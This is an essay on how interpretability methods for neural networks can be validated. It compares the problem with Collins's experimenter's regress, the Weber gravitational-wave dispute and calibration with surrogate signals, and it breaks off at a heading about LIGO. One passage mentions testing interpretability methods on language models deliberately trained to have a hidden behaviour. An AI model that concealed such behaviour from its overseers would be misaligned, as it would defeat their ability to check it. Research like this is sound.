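# The experimenter's regress and epistemic iteration in validating interpretability methods

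## What interpretability methods claim and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An interpretability method takes the network's internal states, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and returns a claim about what they represent or do. People want such claims because nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

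An interpretability method's claim about an ordinary network is hard to check because the correct answer to compare it with usually comes from another interpretability method, which itself needs checking. The sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of circle in experimental physics and called it the experimenter's regress. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang called one way out of such circles epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from imperfect measurements and use the results to correct them in stages.

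### A claim about a novice

Suppose researchers use an interpretability method to claim that a language model internally represents "this user is a novice". This is a claim about the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce while processing an input. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) made almost exactly this claim about three small open models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They wrote one set of sentences in an expert's voice ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and one in a beginner's ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They averaged the activations for each set at one layer and subtracted the beginners' average from the experts'. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and how far a new activation points along it serves as a score for the user's expertise, with a low score meaning "novice". Researchers call such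 a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input or of the computation.

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also lead to claims of this kind. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict, from activations alone, whether the user is a novice. An SAE is a small second network that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. A researcher who looks through the dictionary afterwards may find an entry that is active on beginners' messages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which the SAE turns an activation x into a long list h of mostly zeros and turns h back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use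 of the dictionary, and the experimenter chooses the balance λ. Neither term refers to novices or any other concept, so the entry's meaning comes from the researcher who later labels it.

A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. Here it might be the components that detect the words "just starting" and pass that information to others that favour simpler vocabulary. In an intervention, researchers change activations while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. Fuentes and Mueller added multiples of their direction to a middle layer and found that the models' answers to professional questions became harder to read, according to two standard reading-level formulas. Subtracting the direction made the answers easier to read.

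The word "feature" is ambiguous in a way that matters for checking claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the internal component that carries information (the vehicle) from what the information is about (the content). The novice claim could be wrong about either one. There may be no direction that the network uses as a unit, or there may be one that represents something else, such as how confident the user sounds. Fuentes and Mueller's sentences do not separate expertise from confidence, because they express a user's level or self-perception of competence. In another of their tests, the score was higher when the user named a profession relevant to the question than when the user named an unrelated one, with no change of tone. This counts against the confidence reading, but a direction that tracked how well the job title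 fits the question would also pass that test.

### Three senses in which a method can work

When researchers say that an interpretability method works, they may mean that it ran as designed. For example, a probe for the user's expertise was accurate on examples outside its training set, or an SAE reconstructed the activations closely with few dictionary entries. They may instead mean that the method's output predicts the network's behaviour, for example that users with low expertise scores get simpler answers and that pushing activations along the probe's direction changes the answers as expected. Or they may mean that the output correctly describes the internal process, so that in normal operation the network estimates the user's expertise and uses that estimate to compose the reply. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025)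 distinguishes the last two claims. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's own intermediate steps.

Success in the first sense is weak evidence of success in the third. A probe detects what the activations encode, which may differ from what the network uses. If a prompt contains the words "I'm just starting to learn", the activations will contain some trace of them, and a good classifier will find it whether or not the network uses it.

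Correctly predicting behaviour can still mislead, although it looks like much stronger evidence, particularly when the prediction concerns an intervention. In a hiring experiment, Fuentes and Mueller gave models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked for a yes or a no. Llama-3-8B said yes to 95.3% of them. Adding the expertise direction raised the figure to 98.9%, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 41.2%, so changing the direction clearly affects the decision. Yet without the intervention, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that this model relies more on other attributes, such as adaptability and teamwork. The two Gemma models showed the expected pattern. An intervention can thus change a decision through a direction that the decision does not ordinarily depend on, or does not depend on in the way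 the label suggests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit inside it as a separate network, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. That makes more than 45,000 accounts of how the network computes XOR, all of which match its behaviour perfectly, though most are incompatible with each other.

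A stricter causal test also failed to single out one explanation. The experimenter starts with a candidate algorithm, forces matching values into it and the network, and compares their outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements within the same network.

Results from a toy network may not apply to a language model, and the evidence on scale is mixed. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, with no significant further change beyond four gates. A large model must use its neurons for many tasks, which might eliminate some of the extra interpretations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why, which seems fair.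 Their result at least shows that we can't conclude an account describes how a network works just because it reproduces the network's behaviour.

### Everything is visible except the answer

This difficulty arises even though observation is perfect, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science. A researcher with access to the weights can read every one of them, repeat any computation exactly and alter any activation to any precision. They compare this researcher to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Measurement error, the usual reason for distrusting an instrument, therefore contributes little to the difficulty.

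The complete trace of a network's computation on an input is, in one sense, already a correct explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" and grants that it is valid, causal and falsifiable. But it is almost useless, because it is a very long list of multiplications. People want an account that is short enough to understand and is given in terms of the features the network has learned. These features are not marked in the weights, so researchers have to posit them, and there is no independent list of a language model's "true features" against which to check the ones a method returns.

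Such a list would be a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the method under test. Several authors treat its absence as the main obstacle to evaluation. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* says that interpretable machine learning is hard to evaluate because ground truth is generally lacking, and that only simulated data can supply something like it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that, as a result, researchers struggle to tell an accurate account of a model's computation from a story that people have imposed on it. Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. Researchers can build networks with known features or circuits, which gives those networks a ground truth, but they are unlike the networks people care about.

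For ordinary networks, researchers rely on proxy metrics, which rank methods when the correct answer is unknown. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the usual ones for SAEs: reconstruction error, sparsity, and "loss recovered", which measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Another is the automated interpretability score. A second language model reads texts that activate a dictionary entry, writes a description of the entry, and uses that description to predict which new texts will activate it. An entry that fired only on the phrase "just starting" could score very well under the label "novice user" if the new texts were similar to the first ones. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers justify new SAE designs by small differences in scores like these,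 and later work builds on whichever design scored best.

There is evidence that the scores can rank circuits in the wrong order. The standard score for circuits, also called faithfulness, is computed by replacing all signals outside the circuit and comparing the output with the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models. The circuit with the higher score agreed less often with the model's answers on fresh prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Some mismatch is expected, because the score compares whole probability distributions and the check on fresh prompts compares only final answers. But replacing signals also changes the circuit's inputs, and restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings.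 The score is therefore an imperfect guide even to whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, let alone the process behind it.

A negative control is a less demanding check. Experimenters test a method on a case where they know that what it looks for is absent, so a positive result exposes a fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain responses using a standard analysis. The equivalent for a neural network is to randomise its weights, which erases what it learned in training. The paper reports that a simple probe could still use a randomised language model's activations to distinguish positive from negative film reviews with better than trivial accuracy, presumably because enough of the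 wording survives the random computation. SAEs, circuit searches and causal methods have also yielded plausible explanations of random networks. In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with random baselines and found similar interpretability scores, 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines.

For the novice probe, the control would be to train the same probe on a randomised copy of the model and see how much accuracy remains. The control must repeat the whole analysis, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues about false positives in science generally. If the researchers tried thirty layers and reported the best, they must also pick the best of thirty in the random copy. A method that fails this control is faulty, but passing shows only that the method responded to something training produced, which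 may or may not be what "novice" describes.

### Is there one correct explanation to find?

Saying that the correct answer is missing assumes that there is one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is. They argue that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up some of the structure of its training data, and that an explanation should expose this learned structure. They call the idealised account of it the model's "ur-explanation". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar idea when it compares methods by how well they carve networks "at the joints".

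Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call the belief in "true explanations" one of the field's fallacies. In their example, a model detects tumours in X-ray images, and evaluators often check whether the explanation highlights the area that a doctor has outlined. Biecek and Samek object that for some problems nobody can construct such a reference, and that a decision may have several equally valid explanations. They add that a mismatch may reveal a bad model rather than a bad method, since the model may be looking at the wrong part of the image. This last objection is the strongest, but it counts against using a human's way of doing the task as the reference, not against the idea that there is a fact about how the model does it.

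Williams and colleagues challenge that idea more directly. SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several finer ones, so that "novice" might become "novice programmer" and "novice cook". Researchers usually regard this as a defect because they assume that one of the dictionaries must have the correct level of detail, but Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume this. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the useful level depends on what they want to explain or control.

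*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network has no single correct explanation, but proposes that researchers fix in advance a set of questions about the network, weighted by importance, along with the admissible forms of explanation and a measure of error. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error over the questions, which depends on the network and not on anyone's taste. Explanations may still tie, as in the XOR network, and a method should then report all the tied explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

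This seems the most defensible position, and it narrows the problem of missing ground truth without removing it. Two dictionaries with different levels of detail can both be right, but "the direction tracks expertise" and "the direction tracks how well the job title fits the question" are rival answers to one question, and at most one of them describes what the score measures. A pragmatist may answer that an explanation is worthwhile if it is useful, whether or not anyone can prove that it reflects the true computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) grants this but warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on easy proxies. How much the warning matters depends on the use. Someone who only wants simpler answers from the model can add or subtract the direction and ignore what it stands for. But Fuentes and Mueller found that the score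 shifts with a user's stated race, gender or income, and they interpret the shift as a hidden bias about competence, which depends on the expertise label being correct.

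## Collins's argument and the dispute over gravitational waves

Physicists have also had to judge a detector without knowing what it should detect. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that general relativity predicts when massive bodies accelerate. Six other experiments found none. Collins began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, as he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018). Their dispute became his main example of the experimenter's regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985).

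### The argument, premise by premise

Collins first made the argument in a 1975 paper. In a later summary of it, Collins writes that experimentation is a skilful practice, and that the only direct measure of whether someone has exercised a skill properly is whether they got the right result. The full argument runs as follows:

1. A result counts as correct only if it comes from a working apparatus in competent hands.
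2. Competence depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully write down. No checklist can therefore establish that an experiment was competent.
3. This leaves the result as the test. A working apparatus is one that gives correct results.
4. When the phenomenon is new, scientists do not agree on what the correct result is, because the experiment is supposed to tell them.
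5. So no formal criterion, independent of the disputed result, settles whether the apparatus works.

Collins concludes that scientists end such disputes by negotiating which experiments were competent. They reach agreement partly on grounds that they would not themselves call scientific.

Collins thinks that having someone else repeat the experiment may not help, for reasons that Zuppone (2018) reconstructs in *The Experimenters' Regress*, a doctoral thesis critical of Collins. If a second team gets the same result with quite different apparatus, the result gains strong support. If it gets a different result, the first team can reply that the new apparatus lacked something essential. To refute the first team, the second must therefore copy the original experiment closely, which requires the first team's tacit knowledge. But the only way to tell whether the second team has acquired that knowledge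 is to see whether its copy gives the right result. A third experiment to check the second has the same problem, and so on without end.

Zuppone points out, as the philosopher Uljana Feest did in 2016, that Collins uses the name "experimenter's regress" for both a regress and a circle. The regress is the endless series of checks, and the circle is the mutual dependence of "good detector" and "correct result". The regress arises only because of the circle. If scientists had some other way to recognise a correct result, they could stop after one check.

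### A laser that vaporises concrete

Scientists sometimes do have another way, as Collins found when he studied people building TEA lasers, which are gas lasers that work at atmospheric pressure. The skill spread only through personal contact with someone who had already mastered it, and such contact did not always pass it on. Builders did not know whether they had acquired the skill until they tried to build a laser. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perović retell the case of a builder named Harrison, who had worked with such lasers before and knew experts in the field. He still had great difficulty with two new ones until he found the errors in his apparatus.

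A working TEA laser can vaporise concrete, and everyone agreed in advance that the device ought to work, so nobody needed to argue about whether Harrison had succeeded. Builders could recognise the correct result without first trusting the apparatus, and Collins himself says they broke the circle easily.

Franklin and Perović wonder what the laser case contributes to the argument, given that the replication clearly succeeded. It seems to contribute the evidence about skill, since even an experienced builder could not tell by inspection whether a laser was built correctly. According to Zuppone, the philosopher James Robert Brown disputes that evidence, objecting that the laser was a military device, so secrecy and rivalry could explain why knowledge of how to build it spread so poorly. But whatever made the lasers hard to build, the case also shows a limit to the argument, because an agreed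 sign of success is enough to end the dispute even when the skill is obscure.

### Weber's detector

Weber had no equivalent of the concrete to test his detector on. He hung a large aluminium bar from a wire in a vacuum and isolated it from outside vibration with a stack of lead and rubber. A passing gravitational wave should make the bar vibrate very slightly, and piezoelectric crystals turned the vibrations into an electrical signal. Bars also vibrate for other reasons, so Weber compared two widely separated bars and counted how often their signals peaked together. To estimate how many of these coincidences were due to chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. A wave could not produce coincidences between different moments, so his evidence was the extra coincidences when the records were not shifted. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary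 of Collins's chapter, gives the rate Weber claimed in 1969 as about seven peaks a day.

Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's detection rate at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. Producing that much radiation would soon burn up the universe. Still, Weber's results were credible enough for several groups to try to replicate them. One reason was that his detections seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, which matched the times when his bars pointed towards the centre of the galaxy. This pattern later disappeared. Franklin notes that real gravitational waves would have produced a 12-hour cycle, because the Earth does not absorb them.

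### Why each side dismissed the other

Weber found fault with all six experiments that contradicted him, and even his critics found fault with five of them. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that "distance lends enchantment" in science, meaning that results look more decisive to people further away from the work. From a distance, Weber's claim seemed to have failed six times, but the physicists involved saw six experiments of doubtful quality.

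Weber objected mainly to how his critics analysed their data. They used a linear algorithm to extract pulses from the noise, and he preferred a nonlinear one. He admitted that the linear algorithm was better at detecting the short pulses that most physicists expected. But over long stretches of his data, the nonlinear algorithm gave a clear excess of coincidences and the linear one gave essentially none, so he concluded that the real pulses must be longer than expected. This reasoning is circular in the way Collins describes, because Weber inferred a property of the waves from his results and then used that property to justify the method that had produced them.

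He also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal, which would make his bars more sensitive than the standard calculation implied. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this in 1973 and found no such amplification in their own detector.

Collins lists many other differences between the experiments that a defender of Weber could have used, including the material of the bars, the electronics and the statistical methods. For example, if the critics' bars responded to a different frequency from Weber's, both sides could have been right, and physicists would have learned that the radiation was confined to Weber's frequency band. Physicists were therefore also deciding what gravitational waves were like when they decided which experiments were good.

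Two of Weber's mistakes gave his critics more damaging evidence. He admitted to a programming error that had generated false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart. A gravitational wave moving at the speed of light crosses the Earth in a small fraction of a second, so no wave could have caused those matches. The timing mistake amounted to an accidental negative control that Weber's method failed.

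Critics also suspected Weber of adjusting his threshold, the strength at which a peak counts as a signal, to make the excess as large as possible. He denied it. In 1974 the physicists Richard Garwin and James Levine used a computer simulation to show that adjusting the threshold this way could produce an apparent signal, and another critic, Kafka, showed the same with real data.

Meanwhile the critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They fed test pulses into their detectors to make sure they could detect a signal. They also ran Weber's nonlinear algorithm on their own data and still found nothing, which greatly weakened his main objection.

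### How the dispute ended

By 1975 almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Between 1972 and 1975, Collins asked physicists how they judged the competing experiments. Their answers included the experimenters' honesty and personality, their history of failures, the prestige of their universities, whether they worked in industry or academia, and their nationality. One scientist conceded that these criteria had very little to do with science, but admitted being unable to pick Weber's experiment apart as carefully as they would have liked.

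Collins inferred that no scientific criteria were available to settle the matter. Feiten doubts this inference, because people may use gossip and reputation even when better criteria exist. The objection seems right, since the interviews are good evidence of how physicists formed their opinions but not of whether better criteria were available. Collins has to rely on his argument about skill to show that none were.

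Collins describes the negative results as essentially ambivalent, since a physicist who saw nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that they lacked the skill to find them. In his account, someone had to turn these results into a firm verdict. He credits Garwin with the first unambivalent published rejection, which seemed to prompt others to be equally blunt. *Changing Order* refers to the leading critic only as Q. Members of Q's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a null result "would have just sunk without trace". They saw no point in building a detector like Weber's except to get a result firm enough to publish and end the matter. Collins comments that Q behaved as one would expect of a scientist who realised that evidence and argument alone were not enough.

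Weber never accepted the verdict and defended his results until he died in 2000. In 1976 he answered the accusation about thresholds by publishing counts for a range of settings. The excess over the count expected by chance was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold and more than 4 at some of the higher ones. Franklin found that later papers did not try to answer this evidence, which he takes to mean that Weber had lost all credibility in the field.

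Physicists stopped engaging with Weber before they had answered everything he said. This fits Collins's account, but it does not make them unreasonable. Weber's method had found coincidences between records four hours apart, so other scientists had little reason to study its later output.

### Reasons that persuade without compelling

Franklin and Perović defend the physicists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). They argue that the critics' results were far more credible than Weber's, and that the community made a reasoned judgement when it accepted them. They cite Weber's programming error and four-hour mistake, and the critics' careful cross-checking. But they grant that the physicists applied no formal rule, such as rejecting a claim after four errors but not after three.

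This concession brings them closer to Collins than the tone of the exchange suggests. Collins answers that he never argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. He claims that data are not decisive in the short term as long as some scientists are ready to argue against an interpretation. The critics' reasons persuaded nearly everyone, but Weber could reject them without contradicting himself.

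Thebault and Okasha (2026), in *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, question the common assumption that observations are evidence only when scientists understand their apparatus and have calibrated it. Galileo's observations were evidence even though he knew rather little about how his telescope worked.

In an invented example, physicists give each detector a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case its report is always correct. An unreliable detector reports a signal half the time, whether or not there are waves. The probability of a negative report is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if there are no waves and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if there are, so each negative report multiplies the odds in favour of waves by 2/3. Six independent negative reports multiply them by (2/3)⁶, or about 0.09, and one positive report, like Weber's, multiplies them by 1.5. Physicists who began with even odds would end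 up at between 7 and 8 to 1 against waves, even though they thought each detector was probably unreliable.

Now suppose someone gives Weber's detector the same 20% but the critics' detectors only 1%. The six negative reports then reduce the odds by only about 11%, and Weber's one report outweighs them all. The calculation does not determine which of these percentages is right, and the physicists were disputing this when they argued about competence. The four-hour mistake was a reason to trust Weber's detections less. The calculation also assumes that the six experiments did not share a fault, but Weber believed they shared one, the linear algorithm.

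Franklin and Collins still disagree about what explains the outcome. Franklin attributes it to the evidence. Since 1981 Collins has followed a rule he calls methodological relativism, which forbids sociologists from explaining a belief by saying it is true or rational. He thinks anyone who allows this explanation will stop asking how scientists came to hold the belief.

The rule helps Collins answer the philosopher Larry Laudan, who objected in 1982 that Collins relied on empirical evidence for a relativism that denied any link between evidence and belief. Sociologists can follow it as a working rule without denying that link. But because Collins decided in advance not to explain the physicists' verdict by the quality of the evidence, his account can't show that the evidence was insufficient to explain it.

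Physicists finally detected gravitational waves on 14 September 2015, with instruments that could register a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter in the length of a four-kilometre arm. A historian of science writing on the website Shells and Pebbles called the detection a serious blow to the stronger versions of social constructivism, the view that scientific facts are products of social agreement. Collins was convinced within days that it was "the real thing". As a sociologist, he says the detection changed what physicists take for granted, so that they can now judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, which puts them in a position more like that of the laser builders.

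### An old sceptical argument

*The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) argues that Collins and his critics were repeating an ancient debate about scepticism without noticing. It compares the regress to an argument made by the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus. To decide what is true we need a standard of truth, but to accept that standard we must already have agreed on another standard to judge it by, and so on without end. Sceptics like Sextus recommended suspending judgement. Later "mitigated" sceptics agreed that certainty is impossible but held that some beliefs are still more reasonable than others. Godin and Gingras think this later position also explains how scientists reach consensus. In their view, what Collins calls negotiation is the ordinary argumentation people use when strict proof is unavailable.

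In a 2016 remark that Zuppone quotes, Collins defends his claim to originality by saying that the regress has forerunners, but that they came before anyone had invented the controlled experiment. A better answer would have been that his argument explains why scientists agreed about lasers but fought over gravitational waves, since only the laser builders had an agreed sign of success. Sextus's argument cannot explain this difference because it applies equally to every claim. Godin and Gingras are more convincing than Collins about how disputes end. If scientists can reach reasonable conclusions without formal criteria, the lack of such criteria does not mean that something other than reasons must have decided the matter.

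### Problems that resemble the regress

Even perfectly impartial experimenters would face the regress. Popular accounts sometimes describe it as a loop in which scientists believe a theory because of the evidence and trust the evidence because it fits the theory, and they say that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, keeps the loop going. Confirmation bias has known remedies, and Weber used some of them. He withdrew from processing the data in 1972 and checked that human and computer analyses gave the same results. But even if these precautions had removed all bias, they could not have shown whether his bars were responding to gravitational waves.

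The regress is also similar to the idea that observation is theory-laden. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that evidence is never independent of theory, since even reading a thermometer depends on a theoretical concept of temperature. Yet people who share a theory can still face the regress. Brown points out that the people in the Weber dispute all accepted the theory that predicted gravitational waves but still disagreed about whose detector worked.

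Zuppone sees theory as the way out of the regress. Collins assumes that scientists can learn the correct result only from a good detector, but they can also learn it from a well-supported theory, and general relativity implied that Weber's rate was far too high. This is a gap in Collins's argument, though theory alone did not settle the Weber case. Collins notes that a defender could have explained the high rate by a nearby source, by radiation in a narrow band of frequencies, or by some process that focused the radiation on the Earth. And scientists can use theory this way only when they have a trusted one that predicts what the instrument should find.

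The regress most closely resembles a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine made about failed predictions. A hypothesis *h* usually implies an observation *e* only together with background assumptions *b*. If *e* does not occur, then *h* or *b* is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Here *h* is "waves as strong as Weber's are reaching the Earth", *b* is "this detector would register them", and *e* is "the detector registers them". When the critics did not observe *e*, they rejected *h*, while Weber rejected *b*.

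Duhem and Quine's point applies to any failed prediction. Scientists can often deal with it by testing *b* separately, but Collins gives a reason why they may be unable to. To test whether a detector registers gravitational waves, physicists would need to expose it to some, and in 1975 they had no waves that everyone agreed were there.

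## Calibration with a known signal

Allan Franklin's main reply to Collins is that physicists can test a detector without having the thing it is supposed to detect. They can calibrate it with what Franklin calls a surrogate signal, an input that stands in for the unknown one and whose correct reading they already know. If the detector reads the surrogate correctly, physicists have a reason to trust it that does not depend on the disputed result, and this breaks Collins's circle.

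In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin and Perović give the standard example of a new type of spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths. Hydrogen emits light at a set of well-known wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, physicists have more reason to believe its results for a substance nobody has studied. If it doesn't, they have good reason to doubt its other results.

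Calibration only works if people agree on the correct reading. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, retells a dispute from the 1660s in which they did not. Christiaan Huygens had built his own version of Robert Boyle's air pump. He found that a column of water stayed up in its tube when he pumped out the surrounding air, provided he had first removed the air dissolved in the water. Huygens came to treat this effect as the mark of a good pump, but Boyle thought it meant the pump had left enough air behind to hold the water up. When Boyle saw the effect himself in London in 1663, he still suspected that the pump contained enough air to support three or four feet of water. In 2015 Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump and estimated that the old pumps would have left more than 0.15 atmospheres of pressure, enough to support about five feet of water. Boyle's suspicion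 was therefore reasonable, and the effect Huygens used to calibrate his pump was a sign that it had not removed enough air.

### The pulses that Weber's analysis missed

Weber's critics injected acoustic pulses of known size into their bars as a stand-in for gravitational waves. According to Franklin's 1997 account, which Boyd summarises, all six of the critics' detectors registered the pulses with high efficiency, but Weber's did not. Franklin attributes the difference to the analysis. When the critics applied Weber's nonlinear algorithm, they couldn't find the pulses either. He concludes that Weber's experiment failed a fair test, whatever one thought of the disputed coincidences.

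But Weber believed that real gravitational waves produced longer pulses, so he could say that the test used the wrong kind of pulse. The critics responded by searching explicitly for long pulses and found none.

### Collins's objection and the similarity premise

Collins's objection starts from an ordinary voltmeter. People who calibrate one with known voltages assume that an unknown voltage will act on the meter in the same way. In a passage of *Changing Order* that Boyd quotes, Collins calls this "so slight an assumption as hardly to be worthy of the name". The assumption was much bigger for gravitational waves, because nobody had observed one to compare with the pulses.

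In a short note on the dispute, Collins says that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept calibration with electrostatic pulses, since it was debatable whether the pulses mimicked gravitational waves. An early calibration by Sinsky and the rotating dumbbells built by Aplin and a group at Frascati were closer to gravitational waves, because they acted on the bar through gravity. Collins thinks Weber could have rejected these too, because they used the ordinary gravitational pull of a nearby moving mass, not a wave from a distant source.

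The general argument from calibration has two premises:

1. The instrument gives the correct reading for the surrogate signal.
2. **Similarity premise:** the surrogate signal resembles the unknown signal in every respect that affects the instrument's reading.
3. Therefore, the instrument would give the correct reading for the unknown signal.

"Instrument" here includes the analysis as well as the hardware. The calibration test supports premise 1. Collins objects that it can't support premise 2, because that requires knowing what the unknown signal is like, which is part of what people disagree about when the phenomenon is new. Researchers also need premise 2 when they try an interpretability method on a language model that they have trained to have a hidden behaviour, and then rely on the method for ordinary models.

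The similarity premise requires only that the known and unknown signals be alike in the ways that affect the instrument. A battery differs from an unknown source of voltage in many ways that a voltmeter cannot register, and these do not matter. Which differences matter depends on how the instrument works, so people can support the premise by studying the instrument. The philosopher Eran Tal gives the example of a caliper, which measures an object's width by closing two jaws around it. The simplest way to calibrate a caliper is to measure metal blocks of known width. A more accurate way, which Tal calls white-box calibration, also models how temperature, surface roughness and other conditions affect the reading. Someone with such a model can predict how the caliper will behave on an object that is warmer or rougher than the blocks.

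Even if we reject the similarity premise, calibration can help rule out some signals. When an experiment finds nothing, either the phenomenon is absent or the apparatus can't detect it, a problem Franklin (2004) discusses in *Doing Much About Nothing*. The critics' injected pulses showed that their bars could detect signals like those pulses. Together with the null results, this showed that no such signals of detectable strength had reached the bars while the critics were observing. To keep his claim, Weber had to say how real waves differed from the pulses, and his suggestions could be tested. For example, Drever's group tested his idea about stored energy by injecting pulses too weak to cross the detection threshold, to see whether the bar would amplify them, according to an article in Nautilus.

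Collins is right that Weber could always have suggested another difference, but each suggestion was a new claim about gravitational waves that needed its own support. Someone who doubts the calibration without naming a difference would have equal reason to doubt the voltmeter's, where Collins himself thinks the assumption is trivial.

### How often the premise is in doubt

Franklin concedes that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of experiments in physics. In a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that in most experiments it is clear that the surrogate is adequate, and that physicists work hard to establish this when it is not clear. Collins has also moved closer to Franklin's position. In a 2016 publication with Franklin, he accepts that criteria like Franklin's are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon, but says they are not sufficient "where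 dispute runs deep".

Franklin and Collins therefore disagree less than they seemed to in their earlier exchanges. Franklin is probably right about most experiments, but Collins's argument was always about new phenomena, so pointing to typical experiments does not rebut it. A better answer is that a phenomenon can be new without casting doubt on the similarity premise.

For example, detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, register a short-lived particle such as the Higgs boson only through what it decays into, including narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists calibrate the measurement of jet energies partly with top quarks, which they already know well and which also decay into jets. A new particle may differ from a top quark in many ways, but physicists have good reason to expect a detector to respond to its jets in much the same way.

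In 2017 Perović used the LHC as an example to criticise Franklin's view that calibration is independent of the experiment's outcome. As Boyd explains, physicists first calibrated the LHC's detectors with values from the Tevatron, an older accelerator. Later they fed the LHC's own measurements of the top quark's mass back into the calibration, which improved further measurements of the same mass. Perović grants that using a measurement to calibrate itself would be circular, but he compares the procedure to a long series of instruments, each calibrated with the best results of the one before. He does not think the example supports Collins, because physicists have theoretical and technical reasons for each step.

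Boyd replies that the first step was exactly the kind of calibration Franklin describes, and doubts that physicists would have trusted the later steps without it. Boyd seems right about how the process began, but this doesn't restore the full independence Franklin claimed, since an error in one round of measurement can affect the calibration for the next.

In other experiments the similarity premise would have been false. The historian Peter Galison describes a search for weak neutral currents, an interaction between particles that nobody had yet observed. The original design recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Charged currents, which physicists already knew, produce muons, but neutral currents do not. The apparatus could have passed every test with charged currents and still missed every neutral one. The experimenters changed the design after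 others stressed the theoretical importance of neutral currents. They could do so because theory predicted how the unknown signal would differ from the known one.

The premise is hardest to support when nobody can observe the target. Physicists expect black holes to emit a faint glow called Hawking radiation but have never detected it. Some instead study "dumb holes", fluids that trap sound much as a black hole traps light. *Annotated bibliography* (Yetman, 2023) summarises the debate over whether these experiments tell us anything about black holes. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that they can if the models of the two systems have the same mathematical structure, several different kinds of analogue show the effect, and there is a sound argument that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich answered that this argument assumes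 the models correctly describe black holes, which is the point at issue.

This is Collins's objection in another setting. Using several kinds of analogue makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one fluid, but all the analogues could still differ from black holes in the same way.

### Secret signals in LIGO

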